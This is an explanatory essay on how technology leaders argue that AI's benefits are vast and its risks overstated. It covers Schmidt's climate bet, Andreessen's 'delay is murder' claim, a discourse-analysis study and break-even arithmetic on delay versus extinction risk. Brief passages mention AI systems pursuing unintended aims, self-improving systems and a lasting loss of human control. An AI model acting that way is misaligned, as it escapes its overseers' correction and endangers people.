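# How technology leaders argue that AI's benefits are vast and its risks overstated, and what effect this has on policy

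## What these arguments are and who makes them

Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, governments have had to decide whether artificial intelligence needs its own laws, and the people who finance and build the technology have tried to influence that decision. Some of the best known argue that AI will cure diseases, raise living standards and help repair the climate, and that those who warn about it exaggerate. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, have made this case most bluntly. Others in the industry openly disagree. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects enormous benefits but also thinks AI could bring disaster.

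Optimists make two claims that both support lighter regulation. They argue that AI's benefits are vast, so delay would mean losing a lot, and that its dangers are small, so delay would prevent little harm. These claims need separate proof, because a drug that researchers find with AI is no evidence about whether a terrorist could use the same system to make a pathogen.

The arguments also concern different dangers, and several speakers take one seriously while dismissing another. Misuse is people using AI to do harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its makers or users did not intend. The fear about job loss is that machines will replace workers faster than new work becomes available to them. The environmental harm comes mostly from the electricity that data centres consume. Misuse and misalignment are the usual sources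 of what researchers call catastrophic risk, the possibility of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case.

### Claims, dismissals, scepticism and hype

A benefit claim is a statement, true or false, that AI will bring some large good. A dismissal is a statement that a risk is unreal, negligible or not worth a policy, made without weighing the evidence for that risk. A reasoned sceptic may also conclude that a risk is negligible, or that it is smaller or slower than others believe, but argues from evidence and would change position if the evidence changed.

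Hype is a claim about AI that goes beyond the evidence. Readers can recognise a claim about benefits from its wording, but they have to check the evidence before calling it hype. People also call claims about AI's risks hype. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe researchers who study present-day harms, such as biased hiring software, and who regard predictions of uncontrollable AI as hype. These researchers object that the forecasters assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, which is at least the start of reasoned scepticism. The forecasters reply that their critics often use insults ("fetish", "fearmongering") instead of arguments. Bristow and colleagues treat the two camps as stereotypes and mainly argue that real opinions overlap and cut across them.

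Individual executives also express opinions that fall into more than one category. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls an earlier essay in which he foresaw great advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, then tries to map the risks on the way there. He also warns against "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for anyone who expects catastrophe.) Elon Musk has predicted both the "destruction" of civilisation and an "age of abundance". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, spoke in October 2024 against constraining AI to protect the climate. Two months later, as Confino reported in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (2024), he said that people should seriously consider unplugging systems that begin to improve themselves.

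### Four statements, sorted

In October, an interviewer asked Schmidt whether the world could meet its climate goals as well as AI's energy demand. Schmidt answered that it would miss the goals anyway and, according to ITPro, said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". He was claiming a benefit for AI and stating a policy preference. He granted that the energy needs "will be a problem", so he was not dismissing the risk. But he did not estimate how likely AI was to solve the problem, which readers would need to know to judge the bet.

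In September 2026 Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. This dismisses only a narrow claim, since someone could agree with him and still worry about 2035, or about a disaster that kills millions without ending the world. The problem is the figure of zero, which leaves no room for evidence to change it. As Dina observed in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026), AI laboratories publish risk estimates and danger thresholds and do not use zero. Weeks earlier Huang had only called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science, which Dina rightly reads as a claim about evidence, not probability. He had also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he thought it "too simplistic"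 to dismiss either side entirely. Labels therefore suit individual statements better than the people who make them.

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, made the purest claim of benefit among the four. In a September 2024 essay he listed "fixing the climate" among the "astounding triumphs" that will "eventually become commonplace", a passage that Morris quoted at length in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024). Because Altman wrote "eventually", nothing observed this decade could refute the claim. He conceded, in a line that PC Gamer picked out, that this "will not be an entirely positive story". He also predicted that most jobs will change more slowly than people think. This is the conclusion of a sceptical argument about job loss, but Altman's supporting remark, that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, is an analogy and gives no evidence about pace.

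The fourth statement comes from a critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted the industry's promises. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, he asks whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify Schmidt's bet, and adds that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build it. As defined above, reasoned scepticism concerns a risk, whereas Marcus is sceptical about a benefit, but the same test applies. Answering his question about benefits requires weighing evidence. Schmidt's investments are a reason to be careful about taking his word, but they do not show whether he is right.

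### What the speakers stand to gain

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and is now a general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He therefore has a financial stake in his arguments against restrictions. He is open about this. The essay that made him the best-known advocate of this position ends by promising that the firm will back as many AI engineers as it can.

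Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which companies train and run their AI models. Nvidia reached a valuation of $5 trillion in 2025, and PC Gamer inferred that it gains if the world commits heavily to AI. Axios (2026) described Huang as influential with the Trump administration and reported an interview in which he urged Washington to stop letting "science fiction" guide its policy. Schmidt left Google's leadership years ago, but he may still have a stake in AI. Business Insider noted that in 2022 he founded White Stork, a defence company that develops AI-powered drones.

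The heads of laboratories are harder to classify. Altman and Amodei sell frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and promises of abundance help them attract customers and capital. But warnings may also help sales, since a product that could endanger the world must be powerful. Bristow and colleagues list the corporate value of the extinction story among the factors that complicate the debate. Amodei also benefits greatly from the technology he warns about. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI does 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products.

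The last group is officials who have worked in the industry. The clearest case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump chose in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. An investor in that position can write the argument into policy without first having to persuade someone in office.

These interests are a reason to ask for the evidence behind a speaker's statement, but they do not show that the speaker is wrong. The same is true for people who warn about AI and people who offer reassurance.

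### From 2017 to the split of 2026

Technology leaders were arguing publicly about AI's risks before ChatGPT. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI were irresponsible. Elon Musk, who had just urged the governors of the US states to regulate the technology, replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. No major AI law depended on their dispute.

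In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but few of them ran the industry. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) later identified 19 leading executives and investors, of whom only Musk had signed. In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate AI.

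Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" the following month. He wrote it to oppose new legislation. In an interview reported in Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023), he told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that the demands for new laws had grown to the point where he "couldn't just let that continue".

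The version of Andreessen's essay on the website of his firm, a16z, runs to about 7,000 words. Andreessen starts from the premise that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, from income to health. He argues that because AI can augment intelligence, it can improve all of those outcomes and also lead to new medicines and ways to solve climate change. He then describes the public fear of AI as a moral panic like those that greeted electric light and the car. He divides the people behind the panic into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in reform, and "bootleggers", who profit from it, terms that come from the economist Bruce Yandle.

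Andreessen turns to the risks only after this, and he lists five: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four but accepts the fifth, which he would address with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. In a final passage, he names Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk. He does not list environmental harm, and he mentions the climate only as something AI may help to fix.

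By the definitions above, the essay is a mixture. On jobs, Andreessen gives an economic argument whose steps a reader can check: machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend the savings on other things, and the new demand creates new work. On extinction, he writes that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will", which is a dismissal, but a few lines later he asks what observation would falsify his opponents' theory, which is a fair question. He also says that impugning opponents' motives is not enough, but then calls them paid doomers and members of a cult.

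Over the next two years, AI policy became more cautious and then less so. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and Andreessen published a second, fiercer text, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged at a summit in Britain that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In early 2025, the Trump administration replaced Biden's order with one about removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

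Not all the executives changed their position when the government did. Amodei published a 20,000-word warning in January 2026, though Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had held such fears for years. By September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down and Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, while Huang wanted the industry to go as fast as it could. Huang told CBS News that predictions of extinction were irresponsible, a complaint Zuckerberg had made nine years earlier.

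### Measuring the executives' language

Pérez-Urbina, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried to determine whether leaders really have become more dismissive. A collection of quotations cannot settle this, since anyone can pick quotations that support their view, so he used a more systematic method called critical discourse analysis, the close study of how language expresses and sustains power. He examined what he named the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the superior answer to complex social problems.

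Pérez-Urbina selected the 19 people by fixed criteria. They were the chief executives and technology chiefs of the top five generative AI companies and of Nvidia, the managing partners of large venture firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk. A search for their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words, published since 2017, found 32 texts. Pérez-Urbina kept two each from the seven people who had written most substantially: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The search excluded interviews and social media posts, so the 14 texts include nothing by Huang or Musk. They also include nothing by Schmidt, who was not among the 19.

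Scoring went sentence by sentence. One set of twelve codes marks expressions of the doctrine, such as a utopian future or technology as the engine of progress. Another set of ten marks how the author responds to a concern. Pérez-Urbina converts the counts to a rate per 1,000 words, gives each code a weight of one or two, and adds up a "pro" and an "anti" total for each text. Two figures follow:

adherence = pro − anti

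balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

The study's example is a text of 2,000 words. Six sentences present technology as the driver of progress (weight two) and four put efficiency first (weight one). Counted per 1,000 words, these give 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If the author's responses to concerns add 2 more and the anti total is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5. Balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33, on a scale where 0 is wholly one-sided and 0.5 is even.

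The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but scores varied very widely. Andreessen's two essays were one-sided and at the extreme in favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against. Over time, five of the seven authors came to adhere more closely to the doctrine, and four of those five also became less balanced. Pichai is the clearest example. His 2020 article in the *Financial Times*, "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI", was balanced and leaned slightly against the doctrine. In it, he asked for rules that "consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". His 2025 blog post for the Paris summit, in which he described good policy as dealing with risks "without stymying innovation", scored strongly and one-sidedly in favour.

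These comparisons rest on two texts per author, written for different occasions, and Pérez-Urbina warns that a change in score may reflect a different audience rather than a change of mind. Altman's score went from moderate to extreme between July and September 2024, as large a jump as Pichai's over five years, so a new venue and purpose may be enough to explain a change of that size. The evidence for a surge after ChatGPT's launch is also weaker than it looks. Four of the five texts that did most to marginalise concerns date from after the launch, but so do ten of the fourteen texts in the sample, so an even spread would have put three or four of the five there anyway.

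The larger difficulty is how the study scores its codes. It separates dismissal (rejecting a concern as ignorance or fearmongering) from refutation (a counter-argument against it), which is close to the distinction between dismissal and reasoned scepticism. But it adds both to the "pro" total, giving dismissal a weight of two and refutation a weight of one. A 2,000-word essay whose only coded sentences were ten careful refutations would score 5 for adherence, the same as the illustration above, and zero for balance, which indicates one-sided advocacy. Technical remedies also have a weight of two, so an executive who proposes better software for monitoring misaligned models adds as much to the "pro" total as one who calls the worry fearmongering.

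The study's most striking result is that in 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and followed it with a move favourable to the doctrine. The fourteenth, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no concerns at all. Part of this result follows from the scheme itself, which counts a technical fix as such a move. The scheme also does not assess whether a promise was well founded, so it cannot show that anyone's trust in technology was excessive. The finding that the executives differ widely among themselves is safer, because every text was coded under the same scheme and the gap between Andreessen and Amodei is large. Pérez-Urbina does not claim to have measured how this language affects readers or lawmakers, which he writes would require surveys and experiments.

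## The claim that AI will solve the problem

Pérez-Urbina's scores measure how strongly executives trust technology. Whether they trust it too much depends on what AI can deliver, and they promise a great deal. According to an article in Project Syndicate, Altman's 2024 essay says he expects "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" to repair the climate, establish a space colony and solve the mysteries of physics. In his essay for a16z, Andreessen credits human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He expects AI to bring medicines, climate remedies and "technologies to reach the stars", and he says progress will be very quick "if we let it".

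Andreessen's premise that smarter people do better in life is about differences between individuals. It does not show that a society with more intelligence to draw on will solve problems its members disagree about, although he includes leadership and conflict resolution among the things smarter people do better.

A list of AI's benefits affects policy only when someone concludes from it that governments should leave AI alone. Schmidt drew that conclusion in October 2024, in a short remark about the climate.

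### Schmidt's bet in full

Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* pointed out that Schmidt was speaking on 1 October at an energy summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that he funds. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* reported what he said before the famous line. Schmidt first listed some remedies for the power consumption of data centres, such as better battery materials and lower losses in power lines, then said that AI's "enormous needs" would swamp them all. He called AI "the arrival of an alien intelligence", acknowledged that people might make mistakes in using it, and said that the world would not get there "through conservation". He did expect companies to save energy to avoid large bills.

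The interviewer asked about the climate goals only after this. Schmidt said he expected the world to miss them "because we're not organized to do it", and in ITPro's version he preferred betting on AI to "constraining it and having the problem". He thought that restraining AI would mean giving up a possible solution while still having a climate problem.

The headline of Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* overstates what Schmidt said. He predicted that the world would miss the goals but did not call them worthless.

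His argument seems to need four premises:

1. Present efforts to solve the problem will fail.
2. AI is likely to solve it.
3. Constraining AI would make that less likely.
4. The harm that AI adds in the meantime is smaller than the gain.

Schmidt stated only the first outright, and on the last he admitted the harm without weighing it. An inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance that unconstrained AI solves the problem, *q* the chance that constrained AI does, *B* the value of a solution, and *H* the extra harm from leaving AI unconstrained. The bet is a good one if

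(*p* − *q*) × *B* > *H*

Optimists mostly talk about *B*. But if unconstrained AI had a 10 per cent chance of success and constrained AI had 9 per cent, the constraint would reduce the expected benefit by only one per cent of *B*, however large *B* is. The inequality also helps Schmidt, because his argument does not require AI to be likely to succeed. Climate damage is so expensive that a difference of a few percentage points could justify a lot of extra emissions.

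### Are present efforts failing?

On the whole, Schmidt's forecast has held up. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, summarised the latest *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Warming could return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after peaking at 1.7°C and staying above 1.5°C for decades.

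Each extra tonne of emissions still matters after a climate target is missed, however, because a world that warms by 2.4°C is worse off than one that warms by 1.7°C. Expecting to miss the target is a reason to look for additional solutions, but the emissions AI adds still need to be counted.

Schmidt's explanation for the failure weakens his argument more than his forecast does. If the world is "not organized" to cut emissions, the obstacle is political, and a new battery material will not remove it. Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, wrote in the foreword to its *World Energy Outlook* (2025) that the options for large cuts are "well understood and, in many cases, cost effective". Events in 2026 fit the view that the obstacle is political. Governments at the UN climate talks in November failed to adopt a goal of 35 per cent electrification by 2035. Birol told Evans that the Hormuz crisis, an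 energy shock that has made governments anxious about their supplies, is "turbocharging" electrification.

### What AI emits and what it could save

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The agency's November outlook put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reported that emissions would grow more slowly than electricity use, which would double. That implies the carbon emitted per unit of power would fall by about 15 per cent. The IEA expects the power mix to vary widely by region in 2030, with natural gas supplying around 60 per cent of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in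 China, and renewables about 70 per cent in the European Union.

These numbers are large for a single industry but small on a global scale. In April 2025 the IEA put data centres' emissions at 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.4 per cent of the estimated 41.6 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2024, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. The agency then expected data centres to emit 300 million tonnes by 2035, and a year later it raised that forecast to 350 million. Even the higher forecast is only about double the 2025 figure, far less than the increase of "many orders of magnitude" in harm that Marcus, in his reply to Schmidt, feared continued scaling could cause, since a single order of magnitude is a tenfold increase.

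The IEA estimates that existing applications of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, around 3 per cent of the world's final consumption, by running factories, buildings and grids more efficiently. Thirteen exajoules is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres will use in 2030. The true margin is narrower, since data centres will use more by 2035 and power stations burn more energy than they deliver. Still, if emissions fell in proportion to energy use, a 3 per cent saving would avoid roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about three times what the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035. On this rough arithmetic, achieving about a third of the potential saving would offset the emissions of the whole data-centre industry.

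This is better for Schmidt than many of his critics allow. But the 13 exajoules are a potential saving, not a forecast, and the energy industry has been slow to adopt the tools. Companies surveyed by the IEA blamed a lack of digital skills, fragmented data, cybersecurity worries and weak policy support. Whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall "depends on how it is used", according to IEA slides (2025). Even the full saving would provide 3 per cent of the solution that Schmidt hoped AI would deliver. To win his bet, he needs inventions that do not yet exist and that these estimates leave out.

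The companies' own emissions figures look worse than the global ones. Early in 2025 Project Syndicate cited rises of 48 per cent at Google since 2019 and 29 per cent at Microsoft since 2020. Google emitted 18.8 million tonnes in 2025, up 82 per cent since 2019, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*. The company has pledged to halve its 2019 emissions by 2030. Its emissions rose 18 per cent in 2025 alone, the largest increase it has reported, which Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) attributed largely to the manufacture of AI hardware. Amazon's emissions have risen 58 per cent since 2019, and Meta is reconsidering its climate goal for 2030, according to Barrett's *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026).

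In its defence, Google can point to the agreements it signed in 2025 for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy. Brandt (2026), its chief sustainability officer, stressed in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the company had cut its operational emissions by 2 per cent. The growth in Google's emissions came from its suppliers, whose emissions rose 25 per cent. Brandt acknowledged that the company's AI construction is "currently accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing". Critics also distrust the way technology companies count the clean power they buy, and Project Syndicate dismissed renewable energy certificates as an accounting trick.

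Google also calculates that nine of its products helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, which OneStop ESG described as roughly three times the company's own footprint. The ratio is closer to two if Google's full footprint of 18.8 million tonnes is used. Avoided emissions are also less certain than actual emissions, because estimating them requires guessing, for example, what a driver would have done without the fuel-saving route. The products include Google Earth, Nest thermostats and route planning in Maps, whereas Google is building data centres for chatbots and agents.

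Joshi (2026), in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, objects to this mixing of generative AI with older kinds that use less energy. Joshi is a climate writer and a fierce opponent of the industry's expansion. For years Google claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, and it used the figure in its policy recommendations to the European Union. Joshi and a coalition of campaign groups traced the figure to a consulting firm's guess, extrapolated from a conversation. Google stopped making the claim after they published their finding.

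### What AI has already achieved

Marcus answered that almost every benefit of AI was "promissory", which was fair when Schmidt spoke. He noted that Altman had promised AI would "solve physics" and that nothing of the kind had happened. He also doubted that language models would do much for the climate when they could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles.

That last doubt was soon out of date. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. Their answers were full proofs in ordinary language, which are much harder to produce than a solution to a river-crossing puzzle.

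AI has also improved weather forecasts. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths more accurately than the leading conventional models.

The results in biology bear most directly on Schmidt's account of how AI would help. At Princeton in November 2024 he said that new energy systems require new materials, and that predicting the next part of a protein sequence is not very different from predicting the next word (Princeton University, 2024). On this view, a system that is good at language should also be good at searching for molecules. Even Project Syndicate, which is critical of the optimists, credits DeepMind's AlphaFold with transforming the understanding of protein structures, and other specialised models have designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. Binding is an early step towards a medicine, and success with proteins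 does not show that AI can find battery materials, but these results give some support to Schmidt's hope that AI can help in the search for molecules.

Whether constraints would do any harm also depends on the kind of AI behind each result. Marcus quoted the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who wrote that large language models "are not the AI we need to address climate change". If he is right, a government could limit the energy used by chatbots and video generators without hindering work on climate change, and *p* − *q* would be close to zero. The hurricane model supports his view because it is a specialised system. The Olympiad results are evidence against it, at least as a sign of what language models can do. They came from general-purpose models of the kind that use this energy, and a strict cap on the size of such models might well have delayed them.

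The Project Syndicate article proposes that the largest owners of data centres disclose their emissions by location, that governments tax those emissions, and that new data centres include renewable energy. Measures like these would make dirty electricity more expensive but leave companies free to train whatever they liked. A company could pay a carbon tax and still use AI to look for better solar cells. Governments can therefore bet on AI while constraining it in this way, although Schmidt spoke as if they had to choose.

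### Missing knowledge and missing agreement

Mathematics is ideal for AI because proving a theorem requires only knowledge, and a computer can often check the steps. Climate change is mostly a different type of problem, since solutions can also face political opposition and require physical construction. Optimists who cite AI's success in mathematics as evidence that it will solve climate change overlook this difference.

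Critics call this assumption techno-solutionism, the habit of treating a political or social problem as a technical one that an invention will solve. Project Syndicate argues that even if an AI as capable as a human being arrived within five years and delivered stable nuclear fusion or much better solar cells, countries would still have to build the plants, pay for them and overcome opposition from people who would lose from the change. Many of the technologies for reaching net-zero emissions already exist, but conflicting interests hold up their use. A reader who commented on Marcus' essay said more bluntly that the catastrophe gets worse because people will not tackle it, "not because we don't know what to do".

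Most of the promised benefits depend on knowledge less than pure mathematics does but more than climate politics does. Fusion needs knowledge first and then a great deal of money. A hurricane forecast saves lives only if officials order an evacuation and residents have the means to leave. The less a problem depends on knowledge alone, the less AI's record so far helps predict whether it will be solved.

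Optimists can reasonably reply that cheap intelligence loosens the other limits too. Policies are often unpopular because of their cost, so inventions that lower the cost can increase support. Governments could answer the Hormuz crisis with electrification because engineers had already made electric cars and solar panels affordable. Critics distinguish too sharply between knowing and doing if past research affects what politicians consider possible. AI can also help directly with deployment. Operators already use it to monitor transformers and grids, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* estimates that proven applications could cut energy costs in heavy industry by 3 to 10 percentage points. Andreessen goes further and expects AI to improve leadership and conflict resolution.

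The industry's demand for power may also help. Technology companies signed around 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts by the time of the IEA's 2026 report. Birol concludes that AI, while still an "energy taker", is becoming an "energy maker". This benefit is real, but it comes from the companies' spending rather than from discoveries made with AI, and it would remain if a rule required them to buy clean power.

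The reply is convincing where the obstacle is expense or a shortage of skills. An AI agent may soon be able to do the digital work for which energy companies lack staff. The reply is much weaker where someone stands to lose. A coal region may know that solar power is cheaper and still vote against closing the mine, and a grid operator that does not want to share data will not change its mind because the software has improved. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) presents IEA modelling that points the same way, with energy policies and energy technologies mattering more for future demand than any boost that AI gives to economic growth. Schmidt seems to accept some of this. In a later interview, which The Singju Post transcribed as *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt*, he warned of a 92-gigawatt power shortage for American data centres and called for political will to make the boom end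 well.

### Why a large benefit does not make a risk small

If AI delivers fusion, new medicines and a stable climate, as the optimists predict, *B* in the inequality above would be enormous, but *H* would be unchanged. A very large *B* can make a risk worth taking, which is why patients with serious diseases accept dangerous operations, but it does not make the risk smaller. People who argue that the warnings must be exaggerated because AI will do so much good are using evidence about *B* to estimate *H*.

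Schmidt did not make this mistake about energy. He acknowledged the harm and said he would accept it, which is an honest trade-off, and a more attractive one if waiting would also do great harm. But he did not give the odds of success or say who should decide whether to take the bet. Marcus asked for independent scientists to assess the chances and the downsides, and for society to "have a vote". These demands are justified even if the bet turns out to be a good one, because people who never agreed to it would share in any losses.

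Sometimes a benefit does reduce a risk. Better hurricane forecasts make storms less deadly, and software that finds flaws in computer networks could make break-ins rarer. In such cases a speaker can explain how the benefit reduces the risk, and others can measure whether it does. But a useful capability can also increase risk. A model that can design proteins to bind to chosen targets in the body may help people cause diseases as well as cure them. Stronger evidence that AI can do what Altman and Andreessen promise therefore makes it harder to argue that AI is too feeble to be dangerous.

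## The claim that delay costs lives

If AI will prevent deaths, then delaying it means that some people die who could have lived. Economists would count those deaths as part of the opportunity cost of delay, meaning the benefits that people lose or get later because a technology arrives late. In a June 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen called the development of AI a "moral obligation". His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, went much further and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been stopped from existing, "a form of murder".

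### The charge of murder

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He expects AI to fix "scores of common causes of death", among them car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder". His firm was still promoting the text in January 2026, when it reposted a podcast episode in which its two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), discuss it.

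Most of this argument is ordinary reasoning about risk. When a regulator takes an extra year to approve a good medicine, some patients die who would have lived, and their deaths rarely make the news. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) granted that the manifesto's passage on saving lives would have made a powerful argument if Andreessen had stopped there. But he went on to list "existential risk", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

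Andreessen's use of the word "murder" also creates a problem for his argument, because he counts only the deaths that come from going slowly. If it is murder to block a machine that would have saved lives, it must be at least as bad to release one that kills people. Fortune (2023) raised this the day after he published, asking about the lives that AI could end.

### A break-even rule

A fair count includes the deaths on both sides. Suppose that a law delays AI by some number of years and makes human extinction less likely. Counting only people alive now, and counting each life equally, the delay pays for itself when

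Δ*p* × *N* > *D* × *T*

Here Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of extinction, *N* is the world's population, *D* is the number of deaths AI would have averted each year, and *T* is the length of the delay in years.

In a world of 8.2 billion people, suppose AI would avert one million deaths a year, slightly fewer than road crashes cause. To save more lives than it loses in expectation, a one-year delay would then have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 1 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.012 percentage points (one chance in 8,200). If AI would avert all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the threshold rises to about 0.73 percentage points (one chance in 137).

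If a year of safety research lowered the risk from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent, it would save 41 million lives on average. The delay would save far more lives than it lost if AI would have averted a million deaths in that year, but it would lose more than it saved if AI would have averted all 60 million. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they have different expectations of how much AI would improve medicine.

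The same arithmetic applies to disasters that would not kill everyone. A one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people saves a million lives on average, enough to balance the smaller estimate of AI's benefits.

Counting lives is crude because a cure may give an 85-year-old only a few more years, whereas extinction would take decades from most people. If each person saved by AI gained 10 years and each victim of extinction lost 40, both thresholds would fall to a quarter of their original values. But if AI stopped ageing, both the people who died waiting and those killed in a catastrophe would lose centuries of life, so the threshold would return to about 0.73 per cent.

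### What a delay buys and what it holds up

If a delay does nothing for safety, Δ*p* is zero and Andreessen is right that its only effect is lost lives. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, lists many ways in which a pause could even make things worse. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to secret military projects, or hardware might keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to explain what researchers would do with the time and why their rivals would not carry on.

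*D* should include only the deaths that the delayed systems would have averted. As with work on the climate, a limit on the largest general-purpose models need not slow specialised systems, such as a program that steers cars. If a law held up only a tenth of AI's medical benefits, the threshold of 0.73 per cent would fall to 0.073 per cent. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) "a very unusual case" and say that they champion nuclear energy and medical trials in which volunteers agree to be infected.

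Their ban would still cover research into better AI algorithms, so it would probably affect medicine to some extent. Some future cures will probably depend on general-purpose models too. Andreessen's complaint therefore has some force against a ban this broad, but much less against a law that requires developers to test a model before they release it. Such a law might delay one product by a few weeks.

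Optimists could add that *D* is easy to underestimate because a year's delay also pushes back all the later cures. New medicines need years of clinical trials, so AI may save few people at first, and the harm from a delay may look small. If nothing else is holding up the later cures, though, the loss eventually amounts to a full year of benefits at their mature level.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

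So far the rule has left out future generations. Bostrom (2003) included them in *Astronomical Waste*, and at first his argument resembles an extreme version of Andreessen's. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second it delays settling the supercluster. A utilitarian, who wants to maximize well-being, would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

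Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. Losing ten million years out of a billion is a one per cent loss, so it is no worse than a one per cent chance of losing everything. He therefore considers a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that reckoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one chance in a billion.

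Bostrom also considered the view that potential people in other galaxies should not count for this much, or at all. He wrote that for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will come to exist, extinction is a huge disaster but does not outweigh everything else. If those people had a real chance of living to enjoy the new technology, they would have a strong reason to want it soon. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He first put numbers on that trade-off in 2026.

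### Jones on wealth and longer lives

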